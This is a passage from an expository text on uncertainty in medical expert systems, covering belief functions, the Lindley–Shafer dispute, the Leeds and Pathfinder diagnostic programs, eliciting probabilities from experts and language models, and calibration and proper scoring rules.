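The more serious criticism concerns the 80%. If slippery streets are rare, a truthful man will seldom announce them, so the announcement is a sign of carelessness. With p at 5% and q at 50%, the probability that the acquaintance is being truthful drops from 80% to 29% once he says the streets are slippery. The belief function keeps it at 80%. Laskey (2013), in *Belief in Belief Functions*, explains the disagreement by noting that belief functions don't condition on the parts of the evidence that have no probabilities. Two situations can therefore have the same belief function but different Bayesian probabilities. Shafer answers that nobody can calculate the 29% without knowing p and q, and that someone who can't picture a careless man's remarks as a game of chance has no q at all, rather than an unknown one. This is a good reason to distrust the 32%, but a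 weaker reason to trust the 0.8 when slippery streets are known to be rare, since even a rough figure for p shows that the 0.8 may be far too high.

### Upper and lower probabilities

Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, rejects what he calls the "Bayesian dogma of precision", the assumption that people have the same price for buying and selling a bet. Suppose he produces an urn of coloured balls, says nothing more about it, and asks for the probability that the first ball drawn will be red. One can't treat the colours as equally likely without knowing which colours there are, and Walley considers any precise number inappropriate.

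His theory uses two numbers. The lower probability is the highest price at which someone would buy a ticket on the statement, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which they would sell one. The physician described earlier, who would buy at 0.20 or sell at 0.40, fits this theory and not the standard one. (Belief functions look similar, but Shafer doesn't regard his degrees of belief as prices, or as lower limits on some unknown probability.)

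Ranges also arise when a builder has too few numbers. In the earlier example, where 30% of patients had a fever and 20% had a rash, the share with both could be anything from 0 to 20%. The maximum-entropy rule gave 6%, whereas a program based on Walley's approach would report the whole range. Spiegelhalter and colleagues note that calculating such ranges takes special optimisation methods, which is one practical reason to prefer exact figures in a large network.

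A range of probabilities may not determine what to do. In the opening example, a positive test meant a 15% chance of disease when the prior was 1%, and 67% when it was 10%. If the physician knows only that the prior is between 1% and 10%, the posterior is between 15% and 67%. A treatment that does more good than harm when the chance of disease is above 10% is right across this range, and one that needs at least a 70% chance is wrong across it. But if the treatment is worthwhile above 30%, the better choice depends on where in the range the probability lies, and the theory doesn't determine whether to treat or wait. The physician still has to choose, since doing nothing is also a decision. It may still be better for the program to show that the answer depends on the prior than to pick a prior of 3% and hide that dependence.

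Ranges have a difficulty of their own with complete ignorance. Since priors of 0 and 1 never move, a range from 0 to 1 stays the same whatever the test shows. One way round this, when there are cases to count, is to fix the number of imagined cases at two, say, but leave open how many were cures:

lower probability = s / (n + 2), upper probability = (s + 2) / (n + 2)

Here s is the number of cures among n patients. The drug with 500 cures in 1,000 patients gets a range from 0.499 to 0.501, and the untried drug gets 0 to 1, which is the distinction the doctor was missing. One cure in one patient gives 1/3 to 1. The choice of two imagined cases is arbitrary, and using ten would make the ranges narrow more slowly.

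### Lindley and Shafer

The February 1987 issue of *Statistical Science* included papers by both Shafer and Lindley. Their argument had begun some years earlier with a problem about forensic evidence. Someone breaks a window to enter a building, and glass found on a suspect's clothes bends light almost as much as the window's glass does. Lindley had used a histogram of measurements from other windows to calculate how surprising such a match would be if the suspect were innocent. Shafer (1982) treated the same problem with belief functions and discounted the histogram because it might not be fully reliable.

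Lindley replied that only the probability of guilt matters, however strong or weak the evidence behind it. He illustrated this with the urn containing an unknown share of red balls. He is right about the urn, where the unreliability averages out, but an unrepresentative histogram can make the probability of guilt itself too high or too low. A Bayesian can allow for this, but only by including the possibility in the model, and the 0.5 from the urn does not show the need to do so.

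They also disagreed about what to do when inputs are missing. Shafer (1987) says in *Probability Judgment in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* that most applications lack some of the numbers that a Bayesian analysis requires, and that this is why people turned to belief functions, which use probability more loosely. For Lindley, probability is the only satisfactory description of uncertainty, so a lack of good evidence for an input is no reason to use another kind of number. A builder can always get a number by asking somebody, but in the slippery streets example, changing q from 50% to 90% changed the answer from 32% to 72%. If a program prints only one of these answers, its user can't see how much depends on a guess.

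Another dispute was about what the numbers mean. Shafer's theory compares evidence to a scale of standard examples, such as a witness who is reliable 80% of the time. Lindley asked how anyone could understand Shafer's discount rate except through behaviour. He argued that Bayesian numbers don't need examples involving chance, since Ramsey had defined a belief of 1/2 by indifference between two prizes, and de Finetti had used penalties.

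Lindley based his sharpest argument on the penalties, and he discussed them again in 1987. Under de Finetti's rule, someone who believes a statement to degree a receives a penalty of (1 − a)² if it is true and a² if it is false. Shafer's beliefs of 0.8 that the streets are slippery and 0 that they are not would give a total penalty of 0.04 if the streets are slippery and 1.64 if they are not. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would give lower penalties in both cases, 0.02 and 1.62. Lindley says that under any scoring rule, beliefs that add up to less than 1 never do better than probabilities.

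This objection is decisive if the numbers are forecasts. Shafer can reply that they aren't, since a belief of 0 that the streets are not slippery means only that no evidence supports it. But then it is unclear how a physician should act on the numbers. Shafer's 1976 book did not deal with decisions. He finished a paper on the subject in 1982 but did not publish it until 2016.

Shafer had also complained that the Bayesian method compares two very small probabilities, those of the measurement if the suspect is guilty and if he is innocent. Lindley answered that nearly everything that happens is improbable. Even if there were only ten possible names, the list of names in a class of eight students would have a probability of one in a hundred million, yet it surprises nobody. A small probability is evidence against a hypothesis only if another hypothesis makes the same data much more probable.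 Lindley is clearly right about this, and the likelihood ratio has worked this way in every example so far.

Shafer's last point was that builders on both sides have to do what he calls design. Even belief functions need more structure than a loose collection of if-then rules, because their users must decide which pieces of evidence are independent. Bayesians must decide which facts to condition on and which to use as background for the prior. Shafer thought the real challenge for artificial intelligence was to build programs that could do this design work. Lindley challenged others to name anything that another method can do better than probability, but his challenge doesn't address the design problem, because the rules of probability don't determine the structure of the network. Shafer had predicted in 1985 that Bayesian designs would prevail in systems that do the same job repeatedly under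 constant conditions, and belief functions where each case is an unusual mixture of evidence. CHILD is a good example of the first kind.

### When a second number matters

If a doctor is deciding for one patient, has no chance to learn more, and accepts a single probability, a second number measuring the evidence behind it would not change the decision. If the treatment is worthwhile above 10% and the probability is 12%, the doctor treats, whether the 12% is based on ten cases or a thousand.

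The amount of evidence behind a probability can change a decision when many patients share the same unknown rate. Suppose each of the next 100 patients has a 10% probability of a complication, and the hospital has 15 beds for those who develop it. If the 10% is a well-established rate, the probability that more than 15 patients will need a bed is about 4%. If it rests on the equivalent of only ten cases, that probability is about 23%, because the true rate may be much higher and would affect all 100 patients together. The hospital would be wise to prepare more beds in the second case, although the probability for each patient is the same.

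In other cases, the second number is mainly useful for deciding where to look for data. Suppose only two of the next 50 patients have the disease. If the earlier 12% had the weight of ten cases, it would fall to 5%, and the advice would change from treating to not treating. If it had the weight of a thousand, it would fall only to 11.6%, and the advice would stay the same. A builder with time to check a few of a network's numbers should start with those that have few cases behind them and are close to a point where the advice would change.

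The doctor with two drugs can collect data while treating patients. Suppose that two patients are waiting. If both get the familiar drug, the expected number of cures is 1. If the first gets the untried drug, and all cure rates have the same weight, the chance of a cure is also 1/2. After a cure, the chance for the second patient rises to 2/3, so the doctor uses the new drug again. After a failure, the doctor goes back to the old one. The expected number of cures is then:

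1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1.08

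## Experts' estimates compared with recorded cases

CHILD started from an expert's estimates. In the early 1970s, surgeons in the north of England tested whether such estimates or records of actual cases would make the better program.

### The abdominal pain trials in Leeds

Tim de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, and his colleagues wrote a program to diagnose patients who came to hospital with sudden abdominal pain. It used Idiot's Bayes to divide the probability among seven diagnoses, including appendicitis and "non-specific" pain, which has no apparent cause and usually settles without surgery. The probabilities it used came from records of real patients. According to Hasman's *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, the group first checked how differently doctors understood each item on its form, and left out those on which the doctors differed too much.

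The trial ran from January to December 1971 and covered 304 patients. Researchers gave the computer what a registrar, a surgeon partway through training, had found on first examining the patient. They kept the program's answer from the doctors, and later compared everyone's diagnosis with the final one, which surgeons usually made at an operation:

| | Correct |
|---|---|
| House surgeons, the most junior doctors (266 patients) | 72.2% |
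| Registrars | 77.0% |
| Most senior doctor to see each patient | 79.6% |
| Program | 91.8% |

The program was right about 279 patients and wrong about 25. Eight of those 25 had a condition that was not on its list, and for two the doctors could not agree on what to enter. Someone who always diagnosed non-specific pain would have been right 49% of the time. The senior doctors had an advantage, because they often saw patients hours after the registrar, when the signs had become clearer. Even so, they recognised only 75 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, while the program recognised 84. Surgeons operated on more than twenty patients with non-specific pain, compared with the six they would have operated on if they had followed the program in every case.

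In 1974, de Dombal, Leaper and Horrocks reported similar results for 552 patients, of whom the program diagnosed 91.5% correctly and the senior doctors 81.2%. The doctors also did better during the trial, when the share of inflamed appendices that burst before the operation fell from 36% to 4%. It rose back towards its old level after the trial ended. The doctors had received constant feedback on their diagnoses and had to describe every patient in the program's terms, which may have helped them as much as the program's probabilities did.

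### The same program with doctors' estimates

Surveys of hundreds of patients are slow, and several researchers at the time hoped that doctors' estimates could replace them. David Leaper, de Dombal and two colleagues tried this in 1972. They ran the program on 472 patients, once with data from 600 earlier patients and once with probabilities estimated by six clinicians. It was correct about 91% of the time with the data and about 82% with the estimates. The second figure is hardly better than the senior doctors in Leeds achieved without a computer.

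The method and the patients were the same both times, so the difference of nine percentage points, or about 40 patients, must come from the probabilities used. Leaper and his colleagues concluded that clinicians "often have little idea of what 'true' probabilities are". *Using Belief Functions for Uncertainty Management and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), which quotes this conclusion, also got better results from past cases than from an expert's opinions alone, in a program for liver diseases.

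The experiment compared six doctors' memories with 600 written records, and the records were better. This will not surprise someone who takes probabilities to be frequencies, but it is no evidence against the personal view of probability, because a subjectivist who had seen the records would have used them.

*Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities* (2013) points out that Leaper and his colleagues compared only the final diagnoses and did not identify the kinds of error in the clinicians' estimates. The same paper describes a pilot study in which experts on congenital heart disease gave probabilities that were reliable, though rather too extreme. It suggests that the results may differ because doctors have studied the presentation of heart defects in babies much more carefully than that of abdominal pain. If so, builders of expert systems can't assume that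 the Leeds result holds in every field, and would have to ask whether the experts in their own field have had a good chance to learn the frequencies.

### Edwards's case against hospital statistics

The American psychologist Ward Edwards argued in 1972 that statistics linking symptoms to diseases are usually unavailable and, when available, often unreliable. Shortliffe and Buchanan quoted him at length when they introduced certainty factors. Edwards said that, even with a very good hospital's records, finding how often one symptom occurs with one disease is nearly impossible, let alone a combination of symptoms. He added that diseases change, and this year's flu differs from last year's. Doctors make mistakes in observing symptoms and more in diagnosing diseases, and both kinds of error remain in the statistics. The list of diseases also changes, because doctors draw distinctions that matter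 for treatment, and treatments change. Edwards granted that his objections might be somewhat overstated, and that system builders should use statistics they can both obtain and believe.

The Leeds group had met some of these objections by collecting its own cases on its own form, with defined terms, instead of searching old files. Most builders can't afford to do that. Edwards's own proposal was to divide the work. Experts would judge how strongly each piece of evidence points to each hypothesis, and a computer would combine the judgements by Bayes's theorem. He thought people were much worse at the combining. In one of his experiments, a bag contains either 70% red and 30% blue poker chips or the reverse, with equal probability. Someone draws 12 chips, putting each one back, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. Most people put the probability of the mostly red bag at 70% to 80%. The likelihood ratio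 is:

(0.7 / 0.3)⁸ × (0.3 / 0.7)⁴ = (0.7 / 0.3)⁴ = 29.6

The correct answer is therefore about 97%. These people knew what was in each bag and still drew too weak a conclusion. Leaper's experiment suggests that in medicine, estimating the probabilities is a problem as well as combining them, since a computer did all the combining and the estimates still reduced accuracy.

### Moving the program to other hospitals

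The Leeds program later went to eight hospitals, where more than 250 doctors took part. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) covered 16,737 patients there, about a quarter of them from before the computers arrived. The program now compared each patient with 6,000 cases from 13 countries. Its most probable diagnosis was right for 68.2% of the 5,739 patients for whom doctors used it and the final diagnosis was known. That is far below 91.8%. Doctors tended not to run the program on obvious cases, but allowing for this would have raised the figure only to just over 70%.

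Adams and colleagues explain that registrars examined the patients in the original trial, while more junior doctors examined them in the new trial. A program that receives poorer observations will give poorer answers, however good its probabilities are. Hasman adds that doctors in different places understood the terms on the form differently, so the probability of "tenderness" given appendicitis varies between hospitals even though the disease is the same. Hasman warns that using the program can then become dangerous.

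The priors changed too, because family doctors send different patients to different hospitals. Before the computers arrived, 304 of 600 patients at the General Infirmary in Leeds had non-specific pain, compared with 1,085 of 1,611 at Whipps Cross in London. If a patient's findings are three times as probable with some other cause as with non-specific pain, the probability of non-specific pain is about 26% in Leeds and 41% at Whipps Cross. A program that used the Leeds prior in London would recommend too many operations. Correcting the prior takes only a count of recent patients, but correcting every entry for how local doctors use words would take a new survey.

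In the eight hospitals, the first doctor to see a patient was right 45.6% of the time before the trial and 65.3% during it. Doctors who received only the paper forms improved from 45.7% to 56.7%, while those who had forms and a computer reached 64.8%. More than half of that improvement came with a form that made doctors ask the right questions. Sutton (1989), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, argues that the abdominal pain studies were poorly designed and selectively reported, that the program was less accurate than clinicians, and that future work should concentrate on the forms and the feedback. He goes further than the figures from the eight hospitals require, since forms and computers together did better than forms alone. But because the forms alone came with such a large improvement, the doctors' results can't be used to judge the program's probabilities.

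### Pathfinder, built on one expert's judgements

Pathfinder, the program for lymph-node diseases, covers more than 60 diseases and more than 130 features, most of which pathologists see under a microscope. In *Toward Normative Expert Systems*, Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani (1992) write that most of an expert system's probabilities usually have to come from experts. Some of Pathfinder's probabilities are around one in a million, and estimating one of them by counting would require several million patients with the same disease.

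Bharat Nathwani, a specialist in lymph-node diseases, supplied the probabilities. Pathfinder 1 used Idiot's Bayes, while Pathfinder 2 was a belief network in which features could depend on one another. The network needed 74,854 probabilities, but Nathwani had to give only 13,736, because he could group diseases in which a feature was equally common. This took him 39 hours, or about ten seconds per number. It is hard to believe anyone can tell one in a million from one in a hundred thousand in ten seconds, so the smallest numbers are probably best read as "almost never".

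*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) tested Pathfinder 1 and Pathfinder 2 on 53 cases that other pathologists had found hard enough to refer to Nathwani. A pathologist who was not an expert on lymph nodes entered what she saw. Nathwani then used her list of findings, without seeing the tissue, to rate each version's probabilities from 0 to 10. He did not know which version had produced which probabilities. Pathfinder 1 averaged 8.0 and Pathfinder 2 averaged 8.9.

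Heckerman and Nathwani also compared each version's diagnoses with those implied by Nathwani's own probabilities for the same findings. Pathfinder 1's diagnosis matched in 47 of the 53 cases and Pathfinder 2's in 50. They measured the harm from the disagreements in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. The average loss was 340 micromorts for Pathfinder 1 and 16 for Pathfinder 2. At the $20 per micromort that Nathwani was willing to pay, Pathfinder 2 was worth about $6,000 more per patient, enough to cover the cost of the 40 or so extra hours of work on it after three patients.

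Nathwani thus supplied the probabilities, judged the results and served as the standard for the right answer. The 50 agreements show that the network reproduced his reasoning well, but not that his reasoning was right. Heckerman and Nathwani didn't use the patients' true diseases as the standard because the non-expert missed or misread some features, and an earlier study had found that such mistakes hid any difference between the two versions. But testing their conclusion that Pathfinder 2 was at least as accurate as the expert requires a standard other than the expert. The 94% agreement therefore can't be compared with the 91.8% from Leeds, where the standard was mostly what surgeons found when they operated.

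The evaluation is more useful for showing how an expert's estimates go wrong. Nathwani had first said that certain clusters of immune cells never occur in most of the diseases. While testing Pathfinder 1, he saw small numbers of them where he had expected none. The program did badly in many of those cases, as it must when a possible finding is given a probability of 0. He watched for the clusters in his daily work over the next year and then gave better estimates. Pathfinder 2 did clearly better in 12 cases, in five because Nathwani had given better estimates when he could take another feature into account, and in only three because the patient's findings depended on one another. On 1,270 recorded cases of abdominal pain, programs that modelled such dependence were not significantly more accurate than Idiot's Bayes.

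### How to ask an expert for a probability

Before asking an expert for a probability, a builder has to define the event exactly enough that two people who saw the same patient would agree on whether it had happened. "Severe pain" is too vague, and "pain that wakes the patient at night" is better. The builder then chooses whether to ask how often a disease produces a set of findings or how probable the disease is given the findings. Most physicians prefer the first question, according to Heckerman and colleagues, but it works less well when nobody observes the cause. *A Causal Bayesian Model for the Diagnosis of Appendicitis* (2013) describes a network with theoretical states of the body between the diseases and the symptoms. The expert had the difficult task of judging how often each disease leads to such a state.

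The simplest method is to ask the expert directly, "Out of 100 patients with appendicitis, how many have a fever?" If the expert hesitates, the builder can split up the question. Suppose a disease produces two types of large cell, and the expert has to judge how often a cell is pale. The expert may find it easier to estimate that 60% of the cells are of the first type, and that 90% of the first type and 20% of the second are pale. The program then calculates 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Pathfinder's builders asked about cell colour in this way, and they credit such questions with the five improvements just mentioned.

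A reference bet avoids asking for a number at all. The builder shows the expert a wheel with a red sector and a pointer, and offers a choice between two ways of winning the same prize:

- The expert wins if the next patient with appendicitis has a fever.
- The expert wins if the pointer stops in the red sector.

The builder shrinks the red sector if the expert prefers to bet on the wheel and enlarges it if the expert prefers to bet on the patient. When the expert has no preference between the two bets, the red share of the wheel is the expert's probability. Both bets offer the same prize, so how much the expert values money does not affect the result. The method adapts Savage's comparison with coin tosses for use in an interview.

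Reference bets are slow, and at five minutes each, Pathfinder's 13,736 numbers would have taken more than 1,100 hours. They also fail for rare events, since a red sector with a probability of one in a million would be only 0.00036 degrees wide. Linda van der Gaag and her colleagues, who built a network for cancer of the oesophagus in the Netherlands in the 1990s, gave up on reference bets after poor experiences and designed a printed scale instead. It runs from 0 to 100, with words beside some of the numbers, such as "improbable" at 15, "fifty-fifty" at 50 and "probable" at 85. The expert reads a written question and marks a point on the line, which takes well under a minute.

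Using words alone is quicker still, but people disagree about what they mean. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, found in the 1950s that colleagues who had all signed a report mentioning a "serious possibility" of an invasion had in mind anything from 20% to 80%. A builder can limit this problem by offering only a few words and giving each a fixed number. *Dermtrainer* (2019), a program for skin diseases, ranks 620 diseases using 133 fields for each, or more than 80,000 entries in all. Its dermatologists judged whether a symptom occurs with the disease, does not occur, or is unlikely but may occur. The third option keeps rare symptoms from getting a 0. However, a symptom found in 30% of patients can get the same number as one found in 95%.

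Whatever the method, people's estimates go wrong in some predictable ways, several of which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. People judge an event more common if examples come to mind easily, so a pathologist may overestimate a rare tumour that caused a memorable mistake. They also stay too close to any number they have just seen or heard. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel and then asked people what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The median answer was 25 when the wheel had stopped at 10, and 45 when it had stopped at 65. A builder who asks an expert "Is it about 50%?" therefore pulls the answer towards 50%. People also tend to neglect how common things are, as most of Gigerenzer's gynaecologists did. Asking for the prior and the findings separately guards against this, because the program then combines them, which is the step people get wrong.

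An expert's experience can be skewed even if their memory is perfect. Other pathologists sent Nathwani their difficult cases, and a specialist who sees mainly such cases will overestimate how common unusual forms of a disease are. Referral policies can skew recorded cases in the same way.

### How accurate the numbers must be

All this effort is worthwhile only if better numbers lead to better diagnoses. In the diagnosis worked at the start, a positive test meant a 15% chance of disease. Changing one input at a time gives:

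| Change | Probability of disease after a positive test |
|---|---|
| Detection rate 80% instead of 90% | 14% |
| False-positive rate 10% instead of 5% | 8% |
| Prior 2% instead of 1% | 27% |

A one-point error in the prior nearly doubles the answer, whereas being off by ten points in the detection rate barely changes it. The effect of an error depends on its size relative to the true value, so experts should take the most care when estimating small probabilities.

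In larger networks, errors can partly cancel out. Malcolm Pradhan, Max Henrion and three colleagues tested this in 1996 on networks for diseases of the liver and bile ducts. They converted each probability to odds, multiplied the odds by a random factor, and converted the result back. Even large amounts of this noise only modestly reduced the average probability that the networks gave to the true diseases. In a separate experiment, they changed the numbers that stood for verbal ratings of frequency, which also did little harm.

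Henrion and his co-authors offered two explanations. Random errors go in both directions, so they tend to cancel in an average over many cases. The correct probabilities were also often close to 0 or 1, where an error is less likely to change the diagnosis. If the findings favour a disease by 10,000 to 1 and two of the likelihood ratios are three times too high, the correct odds are still more than 1,000 to 1. But if the odds are 2 to 1 and one ratio is three times too high, the correct odds are 2 to 3, and the diagnosis changes.

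This result is reassuring about clear cases but less so about doubtful ones, where physicians are more likely to want a program's help. It also seems at odds with Leaper's result, in which using estimates instead of data lowered accuracy by nine points, possibly because the errors in Pradhan's experiments were random. Six doctors who learned from the same textbooks may all err in the same direction, so their errors would add up over many findings instead of cancelling. A builder should therefore worry less about rounding than about beliefs that all the experts share and nobody has checked against recorded cases.

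### Records and experts in one network

HEPAR II, a network for diagnosing liver disorders, combines experts' judgment with recorded cases. Agnieszka Oniśko, Marek Druzdzel and Hanna Wasyluk built it around 2000, with about 70 variables. Medical experts helped decide which variables influence which, and the probabilities came from the records of several hundred patients at a clinic in Warsaw. With so few records, many rows of the probability tables had few or no patients. For suitable variables, the builders therefore assumed that causes act independently, as with Holmes's alarm. This made the network's diagnoses 6.7% more accurate than filling the tables directly from the records.

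An expert's judgement can be useful without being a probability. The assumption that causes act independently is a judgement about how the liver works, and it let the builders use each record for more than one row of a probability table. Oniśko and Druzdzel later rounded the probabilities in HEPAR II and other medical networks more and more coarsely, and found little loss of accuracy as long as the rounding produced no zeros. An expert's time therefore seems better spent deciding where the network's arrows should go and which events are impossible rather than just rare than refining probabilities to the second decimal place.

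CHILD's method suits a builder who expects to get records later, and HEPAR II's suits one who already has some records but not enough.

### Probabilities from a language model

Since about 2024, researchers have also taken such numbers from language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. A builder can ask a model, instead of an expert, how often appendicitis causes a fever. The builder can also use it to answer 13,736 such questions, a number that would tire an expert.

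In 2025, Aliakbar Nafar and three colleagues tested a language model's probability estimates on 80 published belief networks, in fields from healthcare to finance. They described each variable to the model, asked it for the conditional probabilities, and measured how far its answers were from the published tables. They compared the results with random numbers, equal probabilities for all values, and the model's own next-word probabilities. Asking in plain words did better than these baselines. The answers were also useful as priors that data could correct, especially where data were scarce.

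These are low baselines for a program meant to advise physicians, and beating equal probabilities does not show that a model can replace Nathwani. The networks were also public, so the models' training text may have included some of the tables or the papers describing them. If it did, the test partly measured memory. Many published tables came from experts, so matching them only shows agreement with expert opinion.

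Other researchers have asked language models for the settings of simpler statistical models. AutoElicit, which Alexander Capstick and two colleagues presented in 2025, asks a language model the same question in many wordings and combines the answers into one prior. In a program that uses home sensors to detect urinary infections in people with dementia, this saved more than six months of labelling cases compared with a prior that contained almost no information. Michael Riegler and three colleagues asked three language models for priors about heart disease and the strength of concrete. All three got the direction of every effect right, such as the higher risk of heart disease in men. But when asked for moderately informative priors, they were often too sure of the size of the effect, which amounts to claiming too many imagined cases. Newer models have since replaced those in these experiments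 and may well do better.

A physician can also skip the network and ask a language model for the diagnosis directly. *ChatGPT‐Assisted Image Interpretation for Inflammatory Bowel Diseases* tested GPT-5 on 238 cases of ulcerative colitis or Crohn's disease. The model and four gastroenterologists all had to name the disease, but only the model also had to give a probability of ulcerative colitis. That probability may be accurate, but it can't be separated into a prior and likelihoods, so doctors at a hospital where Crohn's disease is twice as common would not know which part of it to change.

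It is not obvious what kind of probability a language model's answer is. It isn't the frequency of fever among patients, because it isn't calculated from a count of patients. Nor is it simply a frequency in text. Journals publish reports of rare and surprising cases but not every ordinary one, so strange complications are much more common in written cases than among patients. Some of the text does report real frequencies, from surveys like the one in Leeds, and a good answer may draw on those. But the user usually can't tell whether a given figure comes from 6,000 patients or from a sentence in a textbook.

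Whether the number is the model's own belief depends on how strictly belief is defined. If a model gives 30% to a statement under one wording and 45% under another, it has no single price at which it would bet on that statement. People are inconsistent in this way too, and nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. But a physician can be asked to reconsider an estimate, remembers it, and has to act on it with the next patient, none of which is true of a model that answers each question in a fresh conversation.

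The builder can use the number without settling the matter. On the personal view, a cautious builder can treat the model's answer as one more piece of evidence, give it the weight of a few imagined cases, and correct it with patients' records. The probability in the table is then the builder's own, and the builder is responsible for it. Someone could instead treat the model as an expert in Gaifman's sense and adopt its answer, but few builders should do that yet. A strict frequentist can use the model mainly to find existing surveys.

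## Checking personal probabilities against outcomes

A builder who is responsible for a personal probability needs a way to find out if it was a bad one. Critics say there is none. A single outcome can refute only a probability of 0 or 1. If a physician gives a patient a 15% chance of having a disease, the physician can say that 15% did not rule the disease out if the patient has it, and that the disease was improbable if the patient is healthy.

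This defence gets weaker as cases accumulate. Suppose the physician gives each of 200 patients a 15% probability of being sick, and 90 turn out to be sick. If the physician's probabilities were right and the cases were independent, the chance of 90 or more sick patients would be far below one in a billion. The physician could still call this bad luck, but others could reasonably reject that explanation.

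A person is well calibrated if about 30% of the statements they give a 30% probability turn out to be true, about 70% of those they give 70%, and so on. The statements in each group can be about unrelated things, such as a patient's illness, rain in Denver and the result of an election.

### A score that rewards honesty

The American meteorologist Glenn Brier published a way of scoring forecasts in 1950. Like de Finetti's rule, it penalizes each forecast by the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The Brier score is the average penalty, so lower is better. Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25.

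Suppose that six of ten statements are true. Someone who gives each of them 0.8 and someone who gives each of them 0.6 score:

(6 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.8²) / 10 = 0.28

(6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) / 10 = 0.24

No other single number does better than 0.6. The same holds for a person deciding what to say before the outcome. If they believe a statement to degree p and say q, they expect a penalty of:

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

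Their stated probability, q, affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p, the probability they believe. They therefore expect to score best by stating what they believe. Statisticians call such a score proper.

Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. If the penalty is the plain difference instead of its square, saying 0.6 for the ten statements gives a penalty of 0.48, while saying 1 gives 0.40. Someone who believes each statement to degree 0.6 would do best by claiming to be certain. Researchers used this score to evaluate medical programs in 1983, according to *Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities*.

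The Brier score penalizes errors about rare events only lightly. If a disease has a probability of 0.01% and a physician says 5%, the expected extra penalty is only about 0.0025, about the same as for saying 55% when 50% is right. The logarithmic score, another proper score, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It penalizes people much more heavily for giving a tiny probability to an event that then occurs, and the penalty is infinite if they gave it 0.

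### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster can get a poor Brier score by stating the wrong numbers or by failing to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. To separate the two faults, sort the forecasts into groups with the same stated probability and find the share of true statements in each. The score is then the sum of two averages over all the forecasts:

score = average of (stated probability − share)² + average of share × (1 − share)

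The first average measures calibration and is zero when every stated probability equals the share in its group. The second measures discrimination and is low when the shares are close to 0 or 1.

Suppose that 40 of 100 patients are sick. Physician A gives everyone 40%. Physician B gives 70% to 50 patients, of whom 35 are sick, and 10% to the other 50, of whom 5 are sick. Physician C divides the patients in the same way as B but says 90% and 10%:

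| | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Physician A is perfectly calibrated, but A's forecasts don't help decide whom to treat. Dawid makes the same point in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) about a weather forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain. C is overconfident but still scores better than A. C's forecasts are also easier to correct, because a builder can replace each 90% with 70% but can't tell from A's forecasts who is sick.

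### Heart specialists, weather forecasters and family physicians

*Assessment, Criticism and Improvement of Imprecise Subjective Probabilities*, first presented in 1989, scored experts in this way. Three paediatric cardiologists considered 27 heart diseases and 24 questions that doctors at Great Ormond Street ask over the telephone. For each disease, they agreed on a range, such as 30% to 40%, for how often newborn babies would show each possible finding. David Spiegelhalter and two colleagues then compared the midpoints of these 999 judgements with the findings in 200 babies whose records they collected afterwards.

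The average score was 0.12, ranging from 0.08 to 0.22 across diseases. A disease that shows itself in many different ways could get a high score even if the cardiologists' probabilities were right. Spiegelhalter and his co-authors therefore subtracted the score expected from correct probabilities, which for a yes-or-no question with probability p is p × (1 − p). If the difference is positive on average, the probabilities are too extreme.

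The cardiologists did well by this measure. They had given 297 findings a probability of 41% to 50%, and 131 of these, or 44%, occurred. But their judgements tended to be too extreme. They had given 3,210 findings a probability of 0, and 74 of these, or about 2%, occurred. A program that contained those zeros would have ruled out the right disease each time. Spiegelhalter and his co-authors proposed treating every 0 as a range from 0% to 4%. The cardiologists may not be responsible for all of the error, because they were judging what a specialist hospital would find, while the records contained what other hospitals reported over the telephone.

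Dawid cites a 1977 paper by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, who found that experienced weather forecasters are on the whole well calibrated. Forecasters learn the next day whether it rained and make the same kind of forecast hundreds of times a year, advantages that most physicians lack.

Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024) interviewed 414 family physicians in Istanbul about six imaginary patients for *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*. The physicians' typical estimates were too high for every patient, whether before the test, after a positive result or after a negative one. They put the probability of breast cancer before a mammogram at 10%, compared with 0.2% to 0.3% in the medical literature. They put the probability of cervical cancer after a positive smear test at 50%, compared with 0.14% in the literature.

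Each physician looked after about 3,400 people. If one person in 10,000 has cervical cancer at the time of screening, as the study assumes, a physician will rarely see a case and can hardly learn from experience that 5% is too high.

Ataç and colleagues compared the estimates with published figures rather than patients' outcomes, so strictly they did not measure calibration. At least one of the published figures looks doubtful. For a patient with about a 50% chance of having COVID-19 before testing, Ataç and colleagues give the correct probability after a negative test as 0.04%. That would require a test that missed no more than about one infection in 2,000, and real swab tests miss far more. The most damaging result comes from a question that did not depend on published figures. The physicians received the frequency of an invented disease and the accuracy of its test, and needed only Bayes's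 theorem. They typically answered 95%, when the correct answer was 2%.

### Dawid's theorem

Dawid proved that coherent forecasters must be certain that they will be well calibrated in the long run. Suppose that a coherent forecaster states a probability of rain every evening and learns the next day whether it rained. Someone else picks out days to check, using any rule that depends only on what the forecaster knows the evening before, such as choosing every day with a forecast near 30% or every day after a rainy one. If the selection never ends, the forecaster must be certain that the difference between the share of rainy days among those selected and the average forecast for them will shrink toward zero.

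The permitted rules are much like the betting systems that von Mises excluded from his collectives. Von Mises needed a series with one fixed probability, but Dawid's forecaster can give a different probability every day.

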